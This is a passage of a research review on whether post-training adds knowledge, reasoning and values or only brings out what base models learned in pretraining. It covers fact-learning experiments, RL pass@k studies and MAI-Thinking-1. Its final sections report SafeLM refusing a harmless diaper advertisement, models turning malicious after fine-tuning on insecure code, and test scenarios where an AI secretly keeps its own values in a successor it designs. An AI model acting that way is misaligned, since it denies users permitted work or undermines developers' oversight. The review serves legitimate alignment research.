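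Gekhman and colleagues take the slow learning of new facts as support for the view that models get most of their facts from pretraining. But part of the difference in speed is to be expected, because a model that already knows an answer only has to learn the form of the reply. Models do still learn the new facts from fine-tuning, though slowly.

Gekhman and colleagues also found that fine-tuning only on highly known facts gave a test accuracy of 40.5 percent, while fine-tuning on facts the model sometimes got right gave 43.6. On test questions about facts the model sometimes got right, accuracy was 69.9 percent with the second training set and 60.1 with the first. Both sets taught the same short question-and-answer format and neither contained the test facts, so the gain came from the model getting better at using facts it partly knew, not from new knowledge or format. Gekhman and colleagues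 conclude that most knowledge comes from pretraining but that fine-tuning teaches more than style, which seems right.

The harm from unknown facts also depends on the answers in the training data. When the researchers replaced those answers with "I don't know", the model answered 58.7 percent of test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right. Longer training didn't change that accuracy, but the model answered slightly fewer questions.

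### A rerun with newer models

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with base models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5) and found the same pattern. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on known facts left out of training reached 93 percent within two passes through the training data, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. When the training data contained no unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96 percent.

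They then trained only part of the network. A language model's layers contain attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately.

| Parts trained | New facts learned | Known training facts correct | Other known facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1% | 95% | 93% |
| Feed-forward blocks only | 94% | 100% | 78% |
| Everything | 95% | 99% | 78% |

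Training only the model's attention layers taught it to answer in the required form and left its factual knowledge nearly unchanged. This is close to what the superficial alignment hypothesis describes, but it happened only because the researchers had frozen the parts of the model that would otherwise have learned the facts. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both the form and the facts.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model new facts with little loss of old ones. When Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the predictions of a lightly tuned copy of the model, the drop in accuracy on known facts shrank from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, standard fine-tuning left accuracy on known facts 2.6 points below the base model's, while fine-tuning with the penalty left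 it 3.1 points above, with slightly better ratings for the answers.

Gekhman and colleagues suggested that training on unknown facts teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching a model which countries invented places are in. Some places had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. If the model were just learning to answer regardless of what it knows, both kinds of names should lower its accuracy on real facts equally. With a million invented places, the realistic names lowered that accuracy by 39 points and the identifiers by at most 4. The new facts apparently interfere with old ones about similar-looking names, so that learning that Bergadena is in Greece makes the model more likely to say that Milan is in Greece. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations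 in LLMs* (2025) cites related evidence that the words of a newly learned answer become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

The model learned all one million facts in both versions, so fine-tuning can store a lot of knowledge. If most of an assistant's knowledge comes from pretraining, that is because developers put most of the facts in the pretraining data.

### Facts lost and gained in released models

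These experiments used fine-tuning data designed to teach facts. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after a training step, using nearly 30 pairs, most of them released by developers. Average scores can hide losses, because a model that forgets one president and learns another keeps the same average. The study therefore counted the questions whose answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, across about 100 parts of 12 benchmarks.

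Some answers change only because the model was guessing. Suppose a model scores 80 percent on four-option questions before training and 70 percent after. If it guesses evenly when it doesn't know, three guesses in four are wrong, so if 20 percent of its answers were wrong before training, another 6.7 percent were lucky guesses. About 30 percent of those would be wrong the second time, or 2 percent of all questions. If 15 percent of the answers went from right to wrong, the corrected loss is 13 percent.

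Instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 showed low to moderate corrected losses, where "moderate" means 10 to 20 percent of questions. Losses were highest on questions about culture and general knowledge, and gains were highest in mathematics. Training base models on long reasoning produced larger gains in mathematics and logic, with similar losses. Harmon and colleagues group SFT with reinforcement learning here because the two had similar effects. Larger models generally lost less. Training instruction-tuned models on small reasoning datasets such as LIMO produced little loss or gain, except for large gains on mathematics problems with written answers.

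The counts can't establish that post-training trades facts for skill. Harmon and colleagues note that a model may still know an answer it no longer gives, and that a gained answer often reflects better elicitation. They found coding models that refused to answer with a letter when the options were numbers. They also gave base models solved examples and asked instruction-tuned models to reason step by step, so the prompt changed along with the weights. Because they sampled answers at random, a model that gets a question right four times in five would go from right to wrong in 16 percent of paired runs without any training, and the correction for guessing would remove little of that effect.

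### Where fine-tuning changes a model

If SFT mostly restyles answers, its effects might be concentrated near the output, where the model's next word is computed. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the largest model, the similarity between the two versions' internal representations stayed above 0.98 out of 1 through most of the network, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. When the researchers did their own fine-tuning, the weights near the output also changed most.

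But the layers that changed most weren't the most useful ones to train. The researchers trained small LoRA corrections on GSM8K in one part of the network at a time, keeping the number of trained parameters about the same. In OLMo 2 7B, training one block of intermediate layers gave a score of 37.5 percent, compared with 28 percent for training all layers. In the 1-billion-parameter model, training only the top fifth gave 13.5 percent, compared with 19 percent for all layers. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that a new output layer recovers only part of a chat model's gain in mathematics.

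The result is evidence that learning to solve these problems involves more than a late change of wording, though the scores are suspiciously low. The best configuration of the 32-billion-parameter model reached only 32 percent, less than the 7-billion-parameter model, so the training probably brought out far less than the larger model could do. Zhao, Gong and colleagues also interpret the intermediate layers as the place where new knowledge joins old. Their main test of this interpretation, swapping layers between the base and SFT versions, changed MMLU accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points, which is too little to support it much.

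### What the base models had already seen

Most of these base models date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers disclosed very different amounts about the last part of training.

| Base model | Studied by | What is public about late-stage data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Mistral-7B | Raghavendra and colleagues; Zhao, Gong and colleagues (Mistral only) | Training corpora unpublished |
| PaLM 2-S | Gekhman and colleagues | Training corpus unpublished |
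| Llama 3 and 3.1 | Raghavendra and colleagues; Kaplan and colleagues; Harmon and colleagues | Meta described mixing new datasets into its default data, but hasn't released the corpus |
| Qwen2.5 | Kaplan and colleagues; Harmon and colleagues | Synthetic data in pretraining, including question-answer pairs for the mathematics models; corpus unpublished |
| OLMo 2 | Zhao, Gong and colleagues | Mid-training data public, including FLAN instructions and mathematics problems |

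These gaps matter much more for skills than for facts. Gekhman and colleagues first test which facts a particular base model can recall, so their method works whatever the model was trained on. But if Llama-3-8B had already been trained on worked mathematics late in pretraining, its gains from 7,500 more examples could mean something different from the same gains in a model that hadn't.

Lambert notes in his lecture slides that mid-training and better data mixtures are making base models more flexible, but nobody seems to have rerun Raghavendra and colleagues' scaling experiment on a mid-trained base model from 2025 or 2026. Vergara-Browne and colleagues came closest, using SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, but they adapted the stage-1 checkpoints. Kodama and Oda found that SFT no longer raised their small models' GSM8K scores once the models had trained on instruction data that included the benchmark's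 training problems. If the scaling experiment were rerun on a base model trained this way, the curve for mathematics could be nearly flat from the first example.

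## Capability: whether reinforcement learning creates reasoning or brings it out

Developers attribute much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It is the hardest test of the superficial alignment hypothesis because the gains are large and "format" seems a poor description of them. Yet RLVR also seems to bring out abilities rather than create them, because the model learns only from its own attempts, so training can reward only what the model already does some of the time. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, can use answers that contain facts and methods the model lacks.

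GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for this training, samples a group of attempts at each problem and gives attempt *i* an advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct attempts and lowers it in the wrong ones. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts learns nothing from 99 percent of its groups of eight.

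Reinforcement learning reinforces attempts made by the current model, which may differ greatly from the base model. Suppose a hard problem takes four particular moves, and the base model makes each of them 5 percent of the time, independently. It solves the problem about once in 160,000 attempts, so training on that problem directly would almost never produce a success to reinforce. If easier problems each need only one of the moves, training on them could raise the probability of every move to 90 percent. The model would then solve the hard problem 66 percent of the time, even though each update reinforced something the current model already did fairly often.

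The base model already had the individual skills and lacked only the combination, so whether to call the result a new ability is partly a matter of definition. How much real training runs achieve by combining existing skills is an empirical question.

### What pass@k can detect

Researchers usually study this question by comparing models' pass@k scores at small and large *k*. For example, on a test of 100 problems, a base model might have a 5 percent chance of solving each of 60 problems and no chance of solving the other 40. The table shows three possible results of reinforcement learning.

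| Model | Chance of success per attempt | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% on 60 problems | 3% | 59.6% |
| More reliable | 80% on the same 60 | 48% | 60% |
| More reliable but narrower | 90% on 50 of the 60, none on the other 10 | 45% | 50% |
| More reliable and broader | 80% on the same 60, 20% on 10 others | 50% | 70% |

All three trained models beat the base model when each gets one attempt per problem (*k* = 1). With 100 attempts (*k* = 100), the more reliable model does no better than the base model, which suggests that training only brought out abilities the base model already had. The narrower model fails on some problems that the base model solves, and only the broader model solves any that the base model can't.

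No finite number of failed attempts can show that a base model has zero chance of solving a problem. If its true chance on each of those ten extra problems is one in 10,000, its pass@100 on them is about 1 percent, and a researcher would probably record them as unsolvable. With enough attempts, a program that typed random tokens would solve them too. So a claim that a base model "can" solve a problem means little without the number of attempts.

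### The case that training brings out existing ability

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the most influential comparison of this kind. For mathematics, it compares models that other groups had trained with RLVR with the checkpoints they started from: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Neither Meta nor Alibaba has published what instruction data these checkpoints were trained on, and there are signs that the Qwen models were trained on a good deal of it.

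With one attempt per problem, the trained models were ahead. As the number of attempts, *k*, rose into the tens and hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at *k* = 128. Oat-Zero and DAPO, two models with especially strong scores on the AIME competition, started nearly 30 percent ahead of their base models but also fell behind as *k* rose.

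A model can reach a correct answer by guessing. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right one 63 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the problems that the models rarely solved. On GSM8K, the base model had 25 problems with a success rate above zero but below 5 percent, and for 24 of them it had written at least one sound solution. On AIME 2024 there were seven such problems. One was too ambiguous to judge, and five of the other six had at least one sound solution. These samples are small, but the coding results support the same conclusion, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and the curves crossed there as well. The coding models had started from post-trained checkpoints, however, so their results are weaker evidence about base models.

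The team also trained a model on 2,000 olympiad-style problems. Its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while its pass@256 declined. With each of the six algorithms they tried, the trained model's pass@1 on new problems from the same source remained more than 42 points below the base model's pass@256. By this measure, training made the model more reliable on some of the problems it could already sometimes solve, but it remained unreliable on many of the others.

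Part of the narrowing occurs because training concentrates the model's probability on fewer ways of answering. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's helped it solve slightly more problems at large *k*, but still fewer than the base model did.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets an upper bound on what current RLVR can achieve, but they leave open whether much longer training would exceed it. Their evidence that the base model was already likely to produce the trained model's solutions comes from only two AIME problems. They gave the base and trained models the same prompts, with no solved examples. Because Qwen models' scores depend heavily on the prompt template, some of the gain at *k* = 1 may come from overcoming an unhelpful prompt, which would make the training look even more like elicitation.

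Distillation, in which a model learns by imitating a stronger model's solutions, gave a different result. DeepSeek had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning written by its much larger model R1, and the distilled model solved more problems than the base model at every *k*. Here supervised fine-tuning widened a model's range, while reinforcement learning didn't. But R1 developed its own way of reasoning through reinforcement learning on a bigger base model, so anything new to Qwen in R1's solutions could have come from either R1's pretraining or its reinforcement learning.

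### Better sampling, and 13 parameters

If a base model already writes good solutions occasionally, a better way of choosing among its outputs might replace training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by drawing whole answers in proportion to *p*(answer)^α, where *p* is the base model's probability and α is greater than 1. This makes likely answers much more likely, and the procedure doesn't check whether an answer is correct.

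Sharpening whole answers differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose the opening "Let" leads to two mediocre solutions, each with probability 0.3, and "First" leads to one good solution with probability 0.4. With α = 4, sharpening token by token picks "Let" 84 percent of the time, because 0.6⁴ is much greater than 0.4⁴. Sharpening whole answers picks the good solution 61 percent of the time, because 0.4⁴ is greater than twice 0.3⁴. Computing these probabilities for every possible answer is impossible, so Karan and Du repeatedly rewrite the end of a draft and accept or reject each revision according to its probability.

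With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method raised accuracy on MATH500 from 49.6 to 74.8 percent, compared with 78.5 percent for a version trained with GRPO on similar problems. On the programming test HumanEval, which is outside the GRPO model's training domain, the method scored 57.3 percent and the GRPO model 53.7. Lowering the temperature alone raised the MATH500 score to 69.0 percent, so two-thirds of the GRPO model's apparent gain there required neither training nor a more elaborate sampler. This is good evidence of elicitation for one model on problems of moderate difficulty. The choice of model favours the result, though, because Liu, Chen and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math was trained directly on questions joined to answers.

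*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris et al., 2026) describes an adapter that shrinks the usual LoRA correction to a few trainable numbers, which fixed random matrices spread across the network. Training 13 such numbers with reinforcement learning brought a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters to 91 percent on GSM8K. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 26 bytes.

A method for solving word problems could not fit into 26 bytes, so the model must already have had nearly everything it needed. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. This is probably because it trains the model to reproduce irrelevant details of a demonstration, such as the writer's phrasing, along with the method, whereas a reward indicates only whether the answer was correct. On harder tests such as AIME, Morris and colleagues recovered 90 percent of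 the improvement by training a thousandth of the usual number of parameters. That is still a small change, but the result applies to improvements that ordinary training runs had already achieved on a Qwen model, and a longer run might require a larger change.

### Longer runs and less familiar tasks

*ProRL* (2025), short for "prolonged reinforcement learning", by Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA, reports a run of more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. To keep the model from narrowing its range of answers too early, the researchers penalised it for drifting from a frozen copy of itself. They periodically replaced that copy with the current model so that the model could keep improving.

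The starting model failed some of the puzzles in every sample, while the trained model solved them. Training helped most where the starting model was weakest. On several mathematics benchmarks where the starting model was already strong, pass@128 stayed flat or fell, as Yue and colleagues had found.

*ProRL* started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions. Its results are therefore evidence that reinforcement learning can extend the range of a post-trained model, but not that the same training would have extended the range of the Qwen base model, which might never have produced enough long, self-correcting solutions to reward.

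Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, cite other work with similar findings on artificial tasks (this Yue is not the one who led the pass@k study). In one case, much like the four-move example above, models trained by reinforcement learning to apply functions one after another could then solve combinations that the base model could not. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the two camps disagree mainly because they tested different tasks. Pretraining covers ordinary mathematics and code heavily, leaving little for reinforcement learning to add, but it hardly covers invented puzzles.

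### A model whose whole education is known

To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues built every phase of training themselves. Their models had 100 million parameters and a vocabulary of 2,200 tokens, and were trained only on computer-generated word problems with worked solutions.

A program draws a graph in which each node is a quantity and each link means that one quantity depends on another. It then turns the graph into a story about animals in a zoo, teachers in schools or films at a festival. One story gives facts about the schools in three towns, and the question is how many public high schools Evervale City has. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. The program can check every step of a solution against the graph, and the researchers counted an attempt as correct only if all the steps and the final answer were right, which rules out lucky guesses.

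They pretrained the model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts per problem, it could then solve nearly all problems in that range, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. They then ran reinforcement learning from this checkpoint on about 200,000 problems, using a different range of difficulty in each run.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, every run raised pass@1 but none raised pass@128, which reproduces Yue and colleagues' result. On longer problems, training on 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, and the improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were longer than any in either phase of training. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard helped much less, and the rewards in those runs soon stopped rising.

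The pretraining data in Zhang and colleagues' experiment already had the same form as the test: a problem, a step-by-step solution and an answer. They mention this only in passing, but it is the experiment's most useful feature for assessing the superficial alignment hypothesis. The model had no conversational format to learn and no habit of continuing web pages to unlearn, so the gains in pass@128 can't come from a change of format in the ordinary sense. These gains also meet a stricter standard than a gain in pass@1, although 128 attempts can't distinguish a zero chance of success from a chance of one in 10,000.

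Zhang and colleagues then tested how much exposure to a type of problem the model needs before reinforcement learning. They pretrained it on zoo problems of every length and a varying share of two-operation school problems. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on an even mixture of zoo and school problems with up to 20 operations. When school problems made up 0 or 0.1 percent of pretraining, the model failed to learn the longer school problems. With 1 percent, it learned to solve school problems with up to 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60 points.

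So the model could apply the reasoning it had learned from zoo stories to schools, but only if it had already seen a little material about schools. One percent is still about 100 million tokens. The threshold also depends on the examples. In another experiment, the 0.1 percent of school problems covered the full range of lengths, and the model transferred its skill to schools even when reinforcement learning used only zoo problems.

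Too much preparation in pretraining also reduces the benefit of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning gave its largest boost when 8- to 10-operation problems made up 20 percent of the pretraining data, raising pass@128 on the hardest problems by more than 22 points. At 50 percent, the base model was better and reinforcement learning added less. This is a small example of the triviality argument, since harder pretraining data made the later phase look more superficial.

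### Mid-training against reinforcement learning at equal compute

The same study compares reinforcement learning with mid-training on the same distribution of problems, 80 percent of which had 11 to 14 operations. The comparison needs a common unit, because one reinforcement-learning step involves generating and scoring many attempts. For *N* problems, *r* attempts at each and *L* tokens per attempt, Zhang and colleagues count the cost as

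*T* = (5/3) × *N* × *r* × *L*

in tokens of ordinary training. With six attempts of 2,048 tokens each, a single problem costs as much as 20,480 tokens of mid-training. A budget of 2.1 billion tokens pays for either 4,000 mid-training updates or 100 reinforcement-learning steps.

On problems with 11 to 14 operations, spending 80 percent of the budget on mid-training and the rest on reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, pass@1 was highest with 20 percent on mid-training and 80 percent on reinforcement learning. According to the study's summary, combining the two phases beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 percent on the hardest problems.

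An appendix qualifies that result. With a budget of 4.2 billion tokens, the combination also had the best pass@128 on the hardest problems, but from 8.4 billion tokens upward, reinforcement learning alone did best. Pass@128 on those problems is the study's closest measure of new ability, so mid-training seems to have made such ability reachable with a smaller token budget without being necessary for it.

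That conclusion may not carry over to models trained on the web. Even the version without mid-training was trained on 10 billion tokens of neatly worked solutions, whereas an ordinary stage-1 checkpoint has been trained on relatively few. In IBM's PRISM experiments, Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero on the AIME after reinforcement learning unless mid-training came first. Experiments on a 100-million-parameter model trained only on text about zoos, schools and festivals can show that reinforcement learning can extend a model's range, but not how often it does so in practice.

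### MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft's reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, released in June 2026, comes closer to a full-scale test. The paper *MAI-Thinking-1* documents how Microsoft AI built the model without model-written training text before reinforcement learning and without imitating another company's model. Microsoft AI pretrained the base model, MAI-Base-1, on 30 trillion tokens. It has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token.

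Mid-training used another 3.55 trillion tokens, all from the same corpus. It raised mathematics and science from 21 to 35 percent of the data and kept code at about 55 percent. The team also filtered documents, mainly PDFs, to keep those with structured reasoning and analysis and drop those that merely stated facts. In this case, mid-training added no instructions or synthetic reasoning.

Reinforcement learning then began from a checkpoint with "no prior exposure to reasoning traces", the long records of a model thinking before it answers. At first, the team used a prompt borrowed from DeepSeek that told the model to put its thinking between two tags. The team trained three specialists this way, and the one for science, mathematics and competitive programming had the longest training run. Its dataset contained more than five million problems from textbooks, papers, forums and competition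 archives, with answers that a program or an AI judge could check.

The model attempted each candidate problem 128 times, and the team trained on the problem only if between 10 and 80 percent of the attempts succeeded. A problem that the current model solved once in a thousand attempts had almost no chance of being selected. Every update therefore reinforced solutions that the model could already find, as the elicitation argument requires, but the pool of eligible problems changed as the model improved. The team also raised the limit on the length of an attempt in stages, from 8,000 tokens to 128,000.

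The final model scored 97.0 percent on AIME 2025, averaged over four runs, though Microsoft gives 95.9 percent elsewhere. The technical report states that training lasted "thousands of steps" and plots the rise in the score without stating the starting score.

A change of that length could also contain a lot of information. Each update used up to 12,000 attempts. If marking an attempt right or wrong provides at most one bit, a thousand updates could provide up to 12 million bits, compared with the 208 in Morris and colleagues' adapter. This is only an upper limit, since most of those bits would be redundant, but it allows for much more than a switch between formats.

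The report's excerpts from the model's reasoning suggest what improved. The answer to one AIME problem is the sum of three values of a constant *k*. An early version of the model guessed candidates from the numbers in the question and answered 704. A later version derived four candidates, checked whether each gave a positive *x*, excluded 512 and gave the correct answer, 240. On another problem, the early version assumed that cubing different remainders always gives different remainders, which is false for that problem's modulus. The later version recalled which remainders are cubes and used that fact.

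The 30 trillion tokens almost certainly included the number theory and many examples of people checking their work. The model gained the tendency to recall the right fact and to test its own conclusions. Microsoft AI chose these excerpts to illustrate progress, so we can't tell from them how common each kind of change was.

### How much of the gain came from reinforcement learning

The "from scratch" run was restarted repeatedly. Each time, Microsoft AI collected successful attempts from the reinforcement-learning run, fine-tuned a mid-trained checkpoint on them, and resumed from there, a process it calls self-distillation. This let the team recover from crashes, move from the borrowed prompt to a proper chat format, and switch to newer base models. Because the base models changed, part of the rise in the score may come from better pretraining. The last stages also included supervised fine-tuning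 to merge the three specialists into one model, then a short period of reinforcement learning.

In self-distillation, about a million reasoning traces were enough for a mid-trained checkpoint to match the model that had produced them. LIMO used 817 examples, but started from a Qwen model with extensive post-training. Microsoft AI doesn't claim that a million is the minimum, so the two numbers aren't a fair measure of how much more data the mid-trained checkpoint needed. Traces from late in the run were more useful than early ones, and including very early ones set the model back by many steps. This suggests that the traces taught the model more than to write out its reasoning, since early ones should otherwise have done nearly as well.

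The pretraining data may have included problems from the 2025 AIME, because the competition took place in February 2025 and the web pages in the data run to September. Microsoft AI removed benchmark problems from its reinforcement-learning data and excluded common machine-learning sites from its web data, but discussions of a famous competition appear in many places. The model's 94.5 percent on AIME 2026 is better evidence, because that competition took place after the cutoff for web pages and PDFs. Only the books and journals extend to March 2026.

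MAI-Thinking-1 is good evidence that a model can learn long reasoning without first imitating another model's reasoning. It also weakens the suspicion that reinforcement learning succeeds only when developers have trained the base model on synthetic solutions. *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (Microsoft AI, 2026) says that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited". However, the learning began with 33.55 trillion tokens of other people's work, over half of the base model's data was code, and mid-training favoured the same subjects in which the model later improved.

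The share of AIME 2026 problems that MAI-Base-1 can solve in, say, a thousand attempts with a suitable prompt would show whether reinforcement learning elicits reasoning or creates it. The published curves show only pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt. If the base model solved 28 of the 30 problems at least once, the whole improvement could come from solving those problems more reliably. If it solved only ten, reinforcement learning would have greatly expanded the set of problems the model can solve.

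### Whether text prediction measures capability

OpenAI and Anthropic took up a related question in late 2026, when they discussed how to measure capability so that they could agree on limits to it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, OpenAI released a record of how well its base models predicted company code they hadn't seen. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss, so a lower figure means better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested it as a measure of how far AI may exceed human ability.

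Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the same measure, but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's last point holds on either view of reinforcement learning. A base model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and a trained one that solves it nine times in ten may have the same knowledge and predict ordinary text equally well, but they are very different for anyone using them or worried about their misuse. So even if reinforcement learning only brings abilities out, a measurement of the base model would miss the change that matters most in practice.

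Microsoft AI's data allow a rough comparison between how well base models predict mathematical text and how well finished models from the same families solve problems. The team measured how many bits several base models needed per byte of unpublished mathematical text, with fewer bits meaning better prediction. It also listed the finished models' scores on the February 2026 HMMT, a mathematics competition.

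| Model family | Base model: bits per byte on mathematics | Finished model: HMMT February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.379 | 95.2% |
| MAI | 0.384 | 84.9% |
| Kimi | 0.385 (K2) | 92.7% (K2.6) |

The model whose base predicts text best also has the highest competition score, but Kimi K2.6 scores almost 8 points higher than MAI with a slightly worse base model. Microsoft AI tested the earlier K2 base model, so K2.6's base may be better than the one tested. Microsoft AI chooses its training mixtures by their effect on loss, but it kept the learning rate higher than usual at the end of pretraining because models trained that way did better after reinforcement learning.

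## Values and refusals: where an assistant's dispositions come from

Post-training also affects an assistant's dispositions, including which requests it declines, how it weighs rules against its goals, and whether it deceives people when deception would be to its advantage. A refusal has a format, usually an apology and a reason, but an assistant also has to recognize which requests to refuse. The superficial alignment hypothesis could still hold for dispositions if base models learn them from text and post-training only makes some of them dominant.

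### Refusals before post-training

Zhou and colleagues included only 13 harmful or malicious requests in LIMA's training set, with responses that declined all or part of the request and explained why. The tuned model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, refusing, for example, to give out a celebrity's address. But it responded safely to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and did worse when that intent was implicit. The researchers didn't run untuned LLaMA on the same prompts, so it is unclear how much the 13 examples contributed.

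Base models can refuse without any such examples. In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful instructions to the base and chat versions of three models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B (with Vicuna as its chat version). They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48 percent of the instructions and the chat models refused 90 percent.

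The researchers also found a direction associated with refusal by taking the average difference between each model's internal activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Adding this direction to the base models' activations raised their refusal rate above 88 percent, whether it came from the base version or the chat version. For Qwen and Gemma, chat tuning seems mostly to have strengthened a mechanism the base models already had.

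LLaMA 1 7B, trained on text from before ChatGPT, refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, and it often claimed not to understand or not to be able to help, while Vicuna, its tuned version, gave long moral explanations. Tuning may have changed this model more than the others, although LLaMA 1 was also weaker in general and sometimes just repeated the instruction.

Commenters on these results asked what data the newer base models were trained on. Alibaba included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models in Qwen2's pretraining data, and may have done something similar for Qwen 1.5. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe text, which would remove many examples of people complying with harmful requests. The commenter who raised these points later decided they weren't a full explanation, because LLaMA 1 also refused.

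Another check used Pythia 12B, an older base model trained on the Pile, a public corpus. The model refused 13 percent of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the turns "User" and "Assistant". With Vicuna's system prompt, which describes an AI that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, it refused all of them, though often on the grounds that it lacked the ability.

A base model predicts what the speaker in the prompt would say, so it doesn't have one fixed tendency to refuse. An assistant is more likely to decline than a henchman is, to use one commenter's example. The 48 percent probably overstates how often the base models were responding to the harm in a request, because "I'm sorry, I don't know how to do that" is common on the web and was counted as a refusal.

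Developers can also train for safety during pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports on base models whose pretraining data included regular reflections on safety. Before any SFT, the share of harmful completions on one test fell from 9.89 percent to 2.92 percent, and to 1.01 percent with a variant of the method. Safety learned this early can still be crude. SafeLM, an earlier model pretrained for safety, refused to design a diaper advertisement because it wouldn't help with anything about children's products.

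### One character among many

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) is in effect a superficial alignment hypothesis for character. It proposes that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional figures and AI systems, and that post-training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant.

Much of their evidence comes from fine-tuning that has surprisingly wide effects. When researchers train a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, it may also express a desire to harm people. None of the training examples mention such a desire, but a person who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious, and a model can learn that association from ordinary text. The effect doesn't appear when the user prompts in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code. In another experiment, researchers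 trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, though its training data included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

These results are good evidence that the effect of fine-tuning depends on what the model learned before. They are weaker evidence that pretraining determines the assistant's final character, since in the first case a narrow dataset was enough to make it worse. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and leave open whether anything besides the simulated character drives a model's behaviour.

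Some people conclude from evidence like this that training before SFT forms a model's dispositions and later training selects among them, so developers should train the model on good examples early. Others conclude that later training can override whatever came before. To compare these views, researchers have varied the text about AI that a model is trained on, then given every version the same post-training.

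### Stories about AI in the training data

Web text, from science fiction to safety research, includes many accounts of AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such text makes a model misaligned, meaning inclined to act against its developers' or users' intentions. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. The mid-training data included 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to familiarize the models with the format of the test.

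The four models differed in the AI-related text in their pretraining data. The baseline was trained on ordinary web text. For the second model, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, about 9 percent of the data. The last two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, roughly 1 percent of the total, about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions. The AI systems act badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

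The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly preserve its own values. The researchers wrote synthetic documents for the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, with about 2,800 documents for each action in each question. They wrote none for the 1,503 questions based on a textbook. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

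| What the model read about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

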